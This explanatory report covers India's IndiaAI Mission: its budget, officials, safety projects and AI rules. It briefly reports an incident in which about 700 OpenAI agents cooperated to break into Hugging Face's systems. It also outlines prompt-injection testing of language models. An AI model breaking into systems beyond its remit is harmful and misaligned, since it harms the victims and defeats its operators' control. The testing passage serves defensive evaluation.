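# Who runs the IndiaAI Mission and its Safe and Trusted AI pillar

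## The ministry, the mission and the people in charge

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is responsible for the IndiaAI Mission, India's national programme for artificial intelligence. The Cabinet approved the mission on 7 March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years (just under 104 billion rupees, or roughly $1.25 billion at the exchange rate of the time). Most of the money is for making computing power cheaper, helping Indian teams build their own AI models and financing startups. A very small part is for safety.

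IndiaAI is a budget and a set of programmes, though people often speak of it as an agency. It has no law of its own and no power to regulate. The officials who run it work at several levels of one ministry, so it is easy to credit one of them with another's decision.

### How the programme came to MeitY

In the February 2018 budget speech, the finance minister gave responsibility for a national AI programme to NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, rather than MeitY. That June, NITI Aayog published its National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, a discussion paper that proposed focusing on health care, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport. Press reports in 2019 described a dispute between NITI Aayog and MeitY over which should run such a programme.

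By 2024 MeitY was in charge. The Cabinet's decision, published on PMINDIA, the prime minister's official website, gives the work to the "'IndiaAI' Independent Business Division" of the Digital India Corporation, a not-for-profit company under MeitY. NITI Aayog does not appear in the announcement, though MeitY still uses its 2018 slogan, "AI for All", in answers to Parliament.

### The chain of command

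The Cabinet fixed the mission's total budget, the seven "pillars" it is spent on and the body that does the work. Below the Cabinet, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, sets the ministry's direction and answers to Parliament for everything it does. He takes proposals to the Cabinet but cannot approve a new multi-year budget on his own. Jitin Prasada, the minister of state, is his junior and handles the work Vaishnaw delegates, including many of the written answers to Parliament about the mission.

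S. Krishnan, the MeitY secretary, is a career civil servant, unlike a US cabinet secretary, who is a political appointee. He advises the minister, directs the ministry's staff and answers for its spending. The mission's chief executive, also a civil servant, has the much narrower job of running the IndiaAI Independent Business Division ("the IndiaAI division").

The Cabinet did not define "independent" when it announced the IndiaAI division. The nearest guide is the India Semiconductor Mission, the government's chip programme, which is another independent business division of the same company. The government has described it as having administrative and financial autonomy, meaning that it runs its programme separately from the company's other divisions. The IndiaAI division is not independent of the ministry in the way that a central bank or a court is, since the government appoints its chief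 executive and can move him elsewhere by a single order, and his deputy is a serving MeitY official.

In the purchase of computing power, the Cabinet set the target, the IndiaAI division ran the tender and Prasada, as minister, reported the result to Parliament. The target was at least 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. On 16 August 2024 the division invited cloud companies to apply for a list of approved suppliers. Nineteen companies bid, offering 18,693 GPUs between them, according to his statement in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025).

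The mission's own leadership changed in 2026, and the evidence for who holds each post is more recent for some posts than for others. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) refers to Vaishnaw as Union minister on 6 December. Krishnan spoke to reporters as secretary in late November, and Prasada answered for the ministry in August. The latest firm date for the two men at the top of the mission is June, when their appointment was announced.

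| Post | Holder | Latest date on record | What the post decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT minister | Ashwini Vaishnaw | 6 December 2026 | Direction of policy; what goes to the Cabinet |
| Minister of state | Jitin Prasada | 6 August 2026 | Work the minister delegates |
| MeitY secretary | S. Krishnan | 25 November 2026 | Administration and spending of the ministry |
| Mission chief executive | Saurabh Vijay | 5 June 2026 | Tenders, calls for proposals, daily running |
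| Mission chief operating officer | Sudeep Shrivastava | 5 June 2026 | Operations, under the chief executive |

### The money

Prasada gave the split between the pillars in *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's written answer to the upper house of Parliament on 20 December 2024. The shares below are calculated from his figures.

| Pillar | Purpose | Rs crore | Share |
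|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Subsidised access to GPUs | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Indian-built foundation models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Funding for AI companies | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships, courses, training labs | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development | AI tools for public problems | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets Platform | Shared non-personal data | 199.55 | 1.9% |
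| Safe and Trusted AI | Safety and responsible-AI projects | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 | 1.0% |

The mission allocates about five times as much to overheads as to the Safe and Trusted AI pillar, and 223 times as much to the compute pillar.

Data also gets little funding, which Sahdev (2026) criticises in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*. He argues that computing gets cheaper every year without the Indian state's help and that chips lose their value within a few years, whereas nobody else will collect speech and text in India's many languages. His point about priorities is fair, but the table somewhat overstates the neglect, because model builders also get a sum equal to 25% of their compute spending for other costs, including datasets and staff (Asianet Newsable, 2026).

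These figures are all allocations, and it is much harder to establish what the government has spent. Rajani Ashokrao Patil, the member of Parliament who put the December 2024 question, had asked about "utilisation across various pillars", but Prasada replied with the allocations. Two months later he gave Parliament the same table, with the same figures, but the column was now headed "Total Expenditure". That column still shows the amounts planned over five years, not money spent.

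The best partial substitute is a count by the news site ThePrint, cited in Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* ThePrint went through 304 approvals on the mission's compute portal up to 8 October 2026 and found Rs 1,275 crore of subsidy. That is 28% of the compute allocation, a little past the halfway point of the five years. The figure covers money committed, so the amount paid out may well be lower.

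About 83% of the Rs 1,275 crore went, through 16 approvals, to builders of foundation models. These are large general-purpose systems on which others build applications. Government departments and state-owned companies received 12.5%. Researchers, students and fellows together received 0.8%, and some of them got subsidies of 18 rupees.

### What the mission has delivered

By June 2026 the mission had more than 38,000 GPUs, far more than the 10,000 the Cabinet asked for. Indian startups and researchers can rent them for about Rs 65 an hour.

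Prasada gave the lower house the fullest recent account on 6 August 2026, which the news agency ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The government had picked 20 proposals for Indian foundation models and approved 237 projects for subsidised computing, with 9.318 million GPU hours from 15 suppliers. Vaishnaw had given Parliament the same totals two weeks earlier, as ANI reported in *IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

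There were twenty proposals, but the finished models Prasada named come from four groups: two language models and a product called Indus from the Bangalore startup Sarvam AI, a speech model from Gnani.AI, multilingual models from the university consortium BharatGen, and a video generator from Avataar AI. He also counted 20 AI tools in use at public institutions and 58 state-level centres of excellence that the government had approved. Work had begun on 22 of the centres.

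Dividing ThePrint's Rs 1,275 crore by Prasada's 9.3 million GPU hours gives an oddly high subsidy of about Rs 1,370 an hour, some twenty times what a user pays. The two-month gap between the counts cannot explain so high a figure. Most likely the 237 projects leave out the big model builders, who take most of the money. If so, Prasada's hours greatly understate how much computing the mission has paid for.

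### From Singh to Vijay

Abhishek Singh was the mission's chief executive for most of this period. He has been a member of the Indian Administrative Service (IAS) since 1995. The IAS is the senior civil service, whose officers rotate through the top jobs in central and state government. Singh studied at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur and took a master's degree in public administration at Harvard, according to the International Institute of Communications' *Abhishek Singh*.

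His second stint at MeitY began on 2 October 2019 and lasted six and a half years. Tech Observer's *Abhishek Singh, IndiaAI chief, named NTA Director General in reshuffle* lists him as chief executive during that time of the citizen-engagement platform MyGov, the National e-Governance Division, the Digital India Corporation and the IndiaAI Mission. He was also an additional secretary, the rank below Krishnan's, and director general of the National Informatics Centre, which runs the central government's computer systems. By the time of his transfer he was running both the mission and the Informatics Centre, and had already left the Digital India Corporation, the company that houses the mission.

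On 31 March 2026 the Appointments Committee of the Cabinet, which decides senior postings, moved Singh to the Ministry of Education as director general of the National Testing Agency. The agency runs the entrance examinations for India's medical and engineering colleges, and had faced heavy criticism since 2024, when a medical entrance paper was allegedly leaked. The order temporarily raised the post to secretary's rank and pay for him. Business Today (2026) reported that the order also covered several other senior officials and named no successor at the mission. Some coverage mentioned the move alongside complaints about the organisation of the AI summit in Delhi that February, but no official document connects the two.

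The mission then had no chief executive for two months. On 2 June 2026 IndianMandarins' *UIDAI CEO gets additional charge of CEO AI Mission* (2026) reported the appointment of Saurabh Vijay, and the mission announced it on 5 June. Vijay is an IAS officer of the 1998 intake and a civil engineer by training who earlier oversaw spending in the Maharashtra state finance department. He holds the mission on "additional charge", a civil service arrangement in which an officer holds a second post alongside a main one. In his main post he heads the Unique Identification Authority of India, which issues the Aadhaar identity number to more than a billion people. Sudeep Shrivastava, a joint secretary at MeitY, became chief operating officer on the same day.

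Singh also had two jobs, but both were within MeitY's digital programmes, which he had known for years. Vijay came from outside the mission and was already running a very large organisation. Presumably Shrivastava and the secretary now do more of the work, though no public evidence settles the question. The government reported 20 model proposals within seven weeks of Vijay's arrival, up from the 12 teams in the June announcement, but selection takes months, so some of that work must predate him.

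### The second phase

On 30 January 2026 Vaishnaw told reporters that the first part of the mission was more or less closing and that a second, on a "much larger scale", should follow in five or six months, according to Rediff's *India AI Mission 2.0* (2026). That pointed to June or July. At the February summit he outlined a second part with more research and development, wider use of AI across the economy, and tools for small firms, according to the summary in telecomlive's *Union Minster Ashwini Vaishnaw outlines IndiaAI Mission 2.0* (2026).

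As of 6 December 2026, there was no report that the Cabinet had approved it. A minister's promise needs further approvals before it becomes a budget, as the chip programme shows. In June the finance ministry's Expenditure Finance Committee, which vets large schemes, cleared Rs 1.25 lakh crore for a second phase of the India Semiconductor Mission, according to IANS's *₹1.25 Lakh Crore Outlay for India Semiconductor Mission 2.0* (2026). About two weeks later, Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026) reported that the Cabinet had approved Rs 1.27 lakh crore (1.27 trillion rupees). That is twelve times the budget of the whole IndiaAI Mission.

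The AI mission still has funds despite the delay. Its five years run to 2029, and by ThePrint's count most of the compute money is still uncommitted. But the mission lacks the authority to start anything larger.

### Who answered for Sarvam

In November 2026 a public row tested the chain of command. Sarvam AI, the best-known company that the mission supports, trained its main model, Sarvam 105B, on subsidised GPUs. In the middle of the month it launched Token Factory, which lets businesses use a choice of AI models and pay by the amount of text processed. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) lists Sarvam's own model in the catalogue, along with Google's Gemma and several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. All of these are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Sarvam runs them on machines in India.

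Many people online were angry that Sarvam, which had been the symbol of Indian independence in AI, was selling access to DeepSeek. According to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026), its founders replied that private investors had funded every chip behind the service, and that selling tokens, the small units of text by which such services charge, pays for the costly work of building models. They added that hosting the models in India keeps customers' data in the country. Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026) reported that one founder, Pratyush Kumar, also said the mission's training subsidy had gone to the cloud companies that supplied the GPUs and never to Sarvam.

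Krishnan, the secretary, answered for the government on 25 November, telling reporters that "we do not see any misuse" of the mission's support, according to webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026). He said the mission had paid to build Indian models and was still supporting Sarvam's work towards one with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). The commercial service was separate, he said, and AI companies need revenue. He added that government departments were also using open-weight models to keep data in India.

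The secretary may have spoken instead of Vijay because Vijay is only a part-time chief executive. It could equally be normal practice, since the question was about the proper use of public money and the secretary is the official accountable for that.

A weakness in Krishnan's finding is that he based it on "what Sarvam has told us" and on people's experience of the service. The suppliers bill for subsidised hours, so the ministry ought to be able to check whether any of those hours went to Token Factory, but Krishnan mentioned no such check. The separation is also less clean than both sides suggested. The chips may be private, but one of the models on sale is Sarvam 105B, which the public helped to pay for. That breaks no rule, because the companies keep the intellectual property in the models they build with the mission's help, as Prasada had told Parliament in August.

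Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan had published their criticism the day before Krishnan spoke, and he did not really answer it. They accept that a company with public support has to account for it. Their larger complaint is that the ministry uses committees to give a scarce resource to a few chosen firms while independent researchers and small companies struggle to get any. On that view, clearing Sarvam of misuse does not address the main problem, which is the policy. ThePrint's figures give them considerable support, although training a large model costs so much that any programme that pays for it will appear to favour a few firms.

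The government may soon take a 1–2% stake in Sarvam in return for the subsidised computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission Support*. It would do so through convertible instruments, which turn into shares later. At the report's $1.5 billion valuation, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, and its value would depend partly on how well Token Factory sells.

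## The Safe and Trusted AI pillar and the IndiaAI Safety Institute

The Safe and Trusted AI pillar is a budget line that the IndiaAI division uses to pay for research projects, of which it has selected 13. At Rs 20.46 crore, it is the smallest of the mission's seven pillars. The IndiaAI Safety Institute is a body that Vaishnaw announced under that pillar in January 2025. Much less is on record about the institute than about the projects, and critics dispute whether India has a working safety institute.

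Ministers sometimes conflate the Safe and Trusted AI pillar with the IndiaAI Safety Institute. In July 2025 Vaishnaw told Parliament in a written reply that India had established the institute. According to The Morung Express' *India to host AI impact summit 2026*, he listed bias mitigation, machine unlearning and watermarking as projects under it. But the division had picked its first bias and unlearning projects in October 2024, three months before the institute was announced, and none of the 13 projects is on watermarking.

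### What "safe and trusted" covers

In March 2024, the Cabinet defined the pillar as funding for "Responsible AI" projects, including Indian-made tools, self-assessment checklists for innovators, and guidelines. That wording, which appears in narendramodi.in's *Public AI Compute Infrastructure of 10,000 or more GPUs to be Established*, leaves "safe" undefined, so the themes of the two calls for proposals are a better guide to the pillar's scope. The first call covered bias, privacy, explainability (showing why a model gave the answer it did), synthetic data, machine unlearning, ethical frameworks, governance testing and algorithm auditing. For the second, IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) lists watermarking and labelling, risk assessment, stress testing, deepfake detection and ethical frameworks.

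Nearly all of this concerns harm from AI that people already use, such as a hospital model that works worse for women or a cloned voice on the telephone. Neither list has a theme for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a network, or for loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. "Risk assessment" and "stress testing" are broad enough to include such work, but neither subject appears in the title of any project the division has chosen.

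### From call to award

A project begins when the IndiaAI division publishes an Expression of Interest, a public call for funding proposals on themes it names. Universities, research bodies, startups and companies can apply. Technical evaluators then assess the proposals, and the division announces the winners.

In the first round, the mission chose eight of more than 2,000 proposals, or about 0.4%, according to *IndiaAI Mission Selects Eight Responsible AI Projects* (2024), published by the state broadcaster's News On AIR on 17 October 2024. The second call opened on 10 December 2024 and drew just over 400 proposals. A "multi-stakeholder committee" supplied the technical expertise, and the government announced five winners on 7 October 2025 in the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025).

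The announcement does not name the committee's members or specify who made the final decision. Presumably the division did, since it issues the call and manages the money. Neither round's announcement gives the size of the grants. Splitting the pillar's whole budget evenly would give each project about Rs 1.57 crore (roughly $190,000) and leave nothing for an institute.

The first eight projects below come from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), a written answer to Parliament, and the last five come from the October 2025 release. The IITs are the Indian Institutes of Technology, a group of engineering universities, and the IIITs are institutes of information technology. TEC is the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the telecom department's standards body.

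| Round | Theme | Who is doing it | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine unlearning | IIT Jodhpur | Unlearning in generative foundation models |
| 1 | Synthetic data | IIT Roorkee | Artificial data to reduce bias in datasets |
| 1 | Bias | National Institute of Technology Raipur | Reducing bias in health care systems |
| 1 | Explainability | Defence Institute of Advanced Technology, Pune; Mindgraph Technology | Explainable, private AI for security |
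| 1 | Privacy | IIT Delhi; IIIT Delhi; IIT Dharwad; TEC | Privacy-preserving machine learning |
| 1 | Ethical certification | IIIT Delhi; TEC | Tools to assess a model's fairness |
| 1 | Auditing | Civic Data Labs | ParakhAI, an open-source auditing toolkit |
| 1 | Governance testing | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham; TEC | Track-LLM, risk assessment for language models |
| 2 | Deepfakes | IIT Jodhpur; IIT Madras | Saakshya, a detection framework |
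| 2 | Deepfakes | IIT Mandi; Himachal Pradesh forensic directorate | AI Vishleshak, for faked video, audio and signatures |
| 2 | Deepfakes | IIT Kharagpur | Real-time detection of faked voices |
| 2 | Bias | Digital Futures Lab; Karya | Gender bias in farming language models |
| 2 | Security testing | Globals ITES; IIIT Dharwad | Anvil, a penetration-testing tool |

Eleven of the 13 approved projects involve a university or research institute. The government still counted 13 in a release of 27 July 2026, according to a summary in Ease My Prep's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), a page for civil service candidates, so it had apparently made no further awards in the nine months since the second round.

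### Unlearning, deepfakes and attacks on purpose

IIT Jodhpur's first project is on machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a model after training. This may be needed when someone withdraws consent for the use of their medical records or a court orders a company to stop using a book. Deleting the file doesn't change the model, because training has already spread the information across billions of parameters.

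The sure remedy is to retrain the model without the data. For a large model, that costs too much to do on every request, so researchers look for shortcuts that make the model behave as if it had been retrained. One common method is to train the model further to make it worse at predicting the data it should forget, while keeping it as good as before on everything else. Testers have to check both results, and the forgetting is harder to check because a model that has stopped repeating a passage can still reproduce it when someone rephrases the question or trains the model a little further. Researchers elsewhere have tried the same technique to remove knowledge of weapons from models, which would connect it to work on dangerous capabilities, but the title of the Jodhpur project does not indicate that use.

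IIT Jodhpur is building Saakshya with IIT Madras. The project's full title is "Multi-Agent, RAG-Enhanced Framework for Deepfake Detection and Governance". In a multi-agent system, several AI components divide up a task, so one might examine the face in a video while another examines the voice. RAG is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up relevant documents before it answers. Here the documents could be records of known fakes or the rules on what a platform must remove, but the title doesn't specify which.

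Simple detectors are not enough because they become less accurate as new video generators appear. A program trained on real and fake video learns the small flaws that particular generators leave, and new generators leave different ones. AI Vishleshak, IIT Mandi's project with the state forensic service, works on the same problem under the name "domain generalization", meaning accuracy on kinds of fake absent from the training data. It also aims at explainability, which matters for a forensic service because a court will want to know why the software called a recording fake.

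Anvil comes closest to what safety institutes abroad do. Globals ITES, a private company, is building it with IIIT Dharwad to assess the safety of large language models and other generative systems, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI scales up safe AI efforts with cutting-edge solutions for deepfake detection*. In a penetration test, testers attack a system with its owner's consent. Against a language model, they typically write prompts that try to make it ignore its instructions or reveal private data, or they hide commands in a web page that it will read, and then count how often each attack works. A tool that automates this could test Indian or foreign models. But measuring a model's resistance to such attacks reveals little about what it could do if someone removed its safeguards.

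The gender-bias project is the most specific to India of the set. Digital Futures Lab and Karya are testing language models that give farming advice, and plan to release their benchmark as a public good. Researchers usually test for this kind of bias by asking a model the same question twice, changing only the farmer's gender, and comparing the advice. Women do much of India's farm work, and a foreign laboratory is unlikely to build such a test.

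For all 13, the announcements of the two rounds describe what the teams intend to build and contain no results.

### How the institute came about

People were discussing an Indian AI safety institute by the autumn of 2024. In September, *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024), an essay for the think tank Carnegie India, offered "loose thoughts" on what one might look like, based on discussions with people in industry, government and civil society who favoured a "safety first" approach to AI. In October, *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World* (Sridhar, 2024) described reports that the government wanted a body to develop standards, identify risks, exchange information with other countries and produce evaluation toolkits for Indian companies. MeitY then consulted industry, academics, civil society and international organisations.

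On 20 December Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the upper house, asked whether the institute would advise rather than regulate and how the government would select its members. Prasada gave one reply to both questions. He mostly described the mission's other pillars and attached a list of 27 towns due to receive data laboratories. He said only two things about the institute, that a consultation had taken place and that the government wanted it to be a "key pillar" of AI governance.

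Vaishnaw announced the institute on 30 January 2025, according to NeGD's *Media Interaction on IndiaAI's safe & secure indigenous AI model* (2025). The mission would "incubate" it on a hub-and-spoke model, in which a central office shares out work among universities, research bodies and companies. Its research would use Indian datasets and take account of the country's social and linguistic diversity. Abhishek Singh attended as the mission's chief executive, but IndiaAI's account quotes only Vaishnaw, and the quoted remarks are about the prime minister's inclusive economic thinking rather than safety.

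On 9 May 2025, IndiaAI called for partner organisations to serve as the institute's spokes. The call listed four tasks for the institute: research on Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement; frameworks and guidelines for AI governance; training; and preparing India for "next-generation AI systems". Each partner would set up its own "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell", and the institute would assign work to the cells according to their expertise. Almost any Indian organisation with technical skill in AI could apply. The division extended the deadline from 9 June to 9 July.

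This mandate gives the institute no power to demand access to a model, inspect a company or delay a release, so the institute is an adviser and a research body. That answers O'Brien's first question by implication, but his second still has no public answer.

### What exists now

Officials have described the institute as already established since the summer of 2025. Vaishnaw told Parliament in July 2025 that it had been established, but that same month Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models* reported that the government had issued an Expression of Interest "to set up" the institute. In March 2026 the government's magazine, New India Samachar (2026), wrote that the institute "is working to build AI safety, security, and trust".

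As of 6 December 2026, seventeen months after the deadline for partners, there is no public record of:

- a named head or any staff;
- a budget separate from the pillar's;
- the partner institutions it selected;
- a publication or a model evaluation under its own name.

Some of this may exist without having been publicised. The Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras lists a page titled *AISI (AI Safety Institute)* under its advisory work, which suggests it has some role, though the centre gives no details. But an institute meant to build public trust has little reason to hide its director. The contact address on the 2025 call also appears to belong to a fellow working on the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum, so the institute probably had no office of its own then.

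The IndiaAI Safety Institute has no director on record. Responsibility for it presumably falls to Saurabh Vijay, who since June 2026 has been chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission, which incubates the institute.

The IndiaAI Safety Institute's international standing is just as unclear. In May 2024, India joined 26 other countries and the European Union in a ministerial statement in Seoul supporting cooperation on AI safety. That December, Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* argued that an Indian institute could be the first in the Global South and a bridge between rich and developing countries. By then, ten governments, including Kenya's but not India's, had formed an international network of such institutes. No record has emerged of the Indian institute joining since.

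### Does India have a safety institute?

The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (1 October 2026) assumes that India does not have one. It defines such institutes as organisations that test AI models for risk and develop the science of measuring them. It warns that if India waits, others will decide what AI safety means for the developing world and India "will inherit their answers". The headline is fair by that definition, since there is no public sign that the IndiaAI institute has tested anything.

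Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, who chaired the committee that drafted the national AI Governance Guidelines, has made a similar complaint. In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) praise the guidelines as thoughtful but write that India still needs experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect".

Their evidence is the summer's incident at OpenAI, in which about 700 AI agents cooperated to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open AI research. OpenAI needed about two months, and Hugging Face's own disclosure, to fully understand what its agents had done. They argue that a government relying on developers' reports will be even slower to understand such incidents than the developers themselves. The argument is good, but an Indian inspector would have had no right to enter an American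 laboratory, and expertise alone would not have provided that right.

People who work with AI in industry also want independent testing, as Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) found, but they disagree about regulation. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the testing company AiEnsured, wants a regulator that can investigate incidents and delay the release of an unsafe model. His company would presumably gain from compulsory testing. Chetan Mangalwedhe, founder of TalentiFi-X, thinks binding rules should apply only where companies deploy AI in areas such as hiring, credit and public services, because India overwhelmingly uses models that others have built. He also considers the ability to test AI more important than another set of principles.

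The government's case for its design also starts from the fact that India is not yet pushing the frontier of AI. Analysts told CNA (*Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing*, 2026) that wider adoption and its consequences are a more immediate concern for the country than a slowdown. The failures most likely to hurt Indians would then be local ones, such as a speech system that fails on regional accents or a lending model that infers caste from surnames. Testing for these takes Indian data and people who know the languages, both of which are spread across many universities. A network can use them where they are, and it costs far less than a new national laboratory.

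That is a sound argument for a distributed institute, and Padmanabhuni makes a similar point about Indian conditions, but it does not explain why the partners are still unknown. A hub-and-spoke body depends on a working hub even more than a central laboratory does, because someone has to decide which cell tests what, set common methods and publish the results. The design also helps least with risks that are the same everywhere, such as a model's ability to find flaws in banking software, which hardly depends on the language its users speak.

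### CERT-In and Claude Mythos

That ability became a practical matter for India in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of the model's hacking capabilities. In August, the columnist Lalitagauri Kulkarni cited the episode in Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) to argue that India should build the capacity to assess such models and determine when they are safe enough for its own conditions. She gave the example of Britain, whose AI Security Institute evaluates advanced models before deployment.

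On 3 November, IT ministry sources told reporters that CERT-In, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team, now had access to Mythos. CERT-In handles cyber incidents and, like the mission, comes under MeitY. According to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026), the agency is running controlled tests with limited datasets in an isolated environment. The sources expected the process to be slow because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". The report does not mention the IndiaAI Safety Institute.

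CERT-In is a sensible first user because its job is to find weaknesses in Indian systems before attackers do, and Mythos is good at finding them. Evaluating Mythos itself is a different task, which would involve finding out how far it can get in a network attack without human help and whether it stays inside the environment it is given. CERT-In will learn some of this, since it plans to study the model's capabilities and risks before using it more widely. But it probably cannot measure the model's full strength. That requires switching off the safeguards, as Ravindran and Joshi point out, and there is no public indication that Anthropic has given CERT-In a version without them.

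The access is also at others' discretion, and they can withdraw it. Kulkarni recounts that in June the United States imposed export controls on two later Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company suspended access to both. Less than two weeks later, it restored access for more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions.

CERT-In, a cybersecurity agency, is the only Indian body known to have access to a restricted frontier model, which it received as a user. No Indian body is publicly known to evaluate such models for the state. The safety institute would be the natural place for that work. MeitY is responsible for both bodies and could pass CERT-In's findings to the institute without a new law or a Cabinet decision, but the institute would need someone to receive them.

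## Who makes India's AI rules

India has no AI law. Almost every document that people call an Indian AI rule comes from MeitY, which can publish advice freely but can bind companies only through powers Parliament has given it. Financial regulators have similar powers over the firms they supervise. The same demand, such as a label on AI-generated video, may appear in principles, an advisory, a guideline and a binding rule, but a company breaks the law only if it ignores the binding rule.

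| Instrument | Example | Author | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles paper | Responsible AI papers, 2021 | NITI Aayog | Nothing happens |
| Advisory | Advisory on AI models, March 2024 | MeitY | Nothing directly, though MeitY may say the company broke an existing rule |
| Guidelines | AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | A committee appointed by MeitY | Nothing happens |
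| Rules under an Act | Synthetic-media rules, February 2026 | MeitY | A platform loses its protection from liability |
| Statute | None specific to AI | Parliament | Whatever penalty the Act sets |

### NITI Aayog's principles

NITI Aayog, the think tank that wrote the 2018 AI strategy, published a two-part paper on responsible AI in 2021. The first part, released in February, proposed seven principles based on the rights in India's Constitution: safety and reliability; equality; inclusivity and non-discrimination; privacy and security; transparency; accountability; and the protection of positive human values. The second part, released in August, suggested how government, companies and researchers could apply the principles.

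NITI Aayog advises the government and cannot make rules, so nobody had to follow the principles. Most of them reappear, reworded, in the guidelines MeitY published four years later.

### The March 2024 advisory

The advisory of March 2024 is harder to classify, because MeitY called it advice but worded part of it as an order. In late February, a user had asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist and received an unflattering answer. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then minister of state at MeitY, said publicly that the answer broke India's internet rules.

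On 1 March, weeks before a general election, the ministry sent its advisory to online platforms. The ministry told them to ensure that their AI systems did not produce unlawful content, discriminate or threaten the integrity of elections, and to label output that might be unreliable. They also had to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested or unreliable models to Indian users, and report back within 15 days. Since all language models make mistakes, the permission clause, read literally, covered every one of them.

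Startup founders and investors objected at once. Chandrasekhar replied on social media that only large platforms would need permission and that startups were exempt, although the advisory had no such exemption. He described permission, labels and user consent as a kind of insurance for companies against consumer lawsuits. He also said the advisory only reminded platforms of their duties under existing law, which is hard to reconcile with its new requirement to ask permission.

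On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with a second one, which dropped the permission clause and the report. AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rules, lists what remained: platforms should prevent bias, warn users that AI output may be wrong, tell them the consequences of posting unlawful material, and put labels or identifying metadata on possible deepfakes. Chandrasekhar lost his race for a lower-house seat that spring and left office in June 2024, when Prasada took over as minister of state.

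Neither version of the advisory was binding by itself. The Information Technology Act of 2000 (the IT Act) lets the ministry make rules, which it must publish in the official gazette and lay before Parliament. The ministry did neither with the advisories, and the Act does not require permission to release software.

The duties that do bind platforms are conditions of a legal protection in Section 79 of the Act, known as safe harbour. It protects "intermediaries", companies that carry other people's content, from liability for that content as long as they take the precautions set out in the IT Rules of 2021. A platform that breaks the Rules loses this protection and faces action or prosecution under other laws, as the government told the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2024). The parts of the 2024 advisories that repeated these precautions therefore described a real duty, but no rule supported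 the permission clause.

The ministry's later conduct supports this reading. In March 2026 it published draft changes to the IT Rules that would make intermediaries follow its advisories, guidelines and codes of practice or risk losing their safe harbour. It would hardly need such a rule if advisories were already binding. The draft would also require each advisory to be in writing and state its legal basis, which would have been difficult to state for the permission clause. The ministry took comments until 7 May, and on 1 July AZB & Partners still listed the change as a draft.

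MeitY has also returned to something close to advance permission by threatening action under Section 79. After WhatsApp announced optional usernames on 29 June 2026, the ministry gave it three days to explain why the feature should not lead to such action. Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, reports that the ministry also asked WhatsApp to delay the Indian launch until consultations were finished. Usernames are not an AI feature, but the ministry could use the same threat against one.

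### The AI Governance Guidelines

The Guidelines began as a report by a sub-committee under the government's principal scientific adviser. MeitY published it on 6 January 2025 and took comments until 27 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on MeitY report on AI governance guidelines development*. In July the ministry appointed a new committee under Balaraman Ravindran to write the final version. Its members included Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India and the technology lawyers Rahul Matthan and Amlan Mohanty. Mohanty had already co-written a study for the think tank Carnegie India, *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), on what government, industry and civil society thought about new AI rules.

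The result, MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), came out on 5 November. It has seven principles, or "sutras": trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, understandable by design, and safety, resilience and sustainability. The committee adapted them from an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank.

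"Innovation over restraint" has no counterpart in NITI Aayog's list. The principle is that responsible innovation should come before caution, "all other things being equal". Read literally, that condition limits the principle to close cases, because other things are seldom equal when a product might hurt people.

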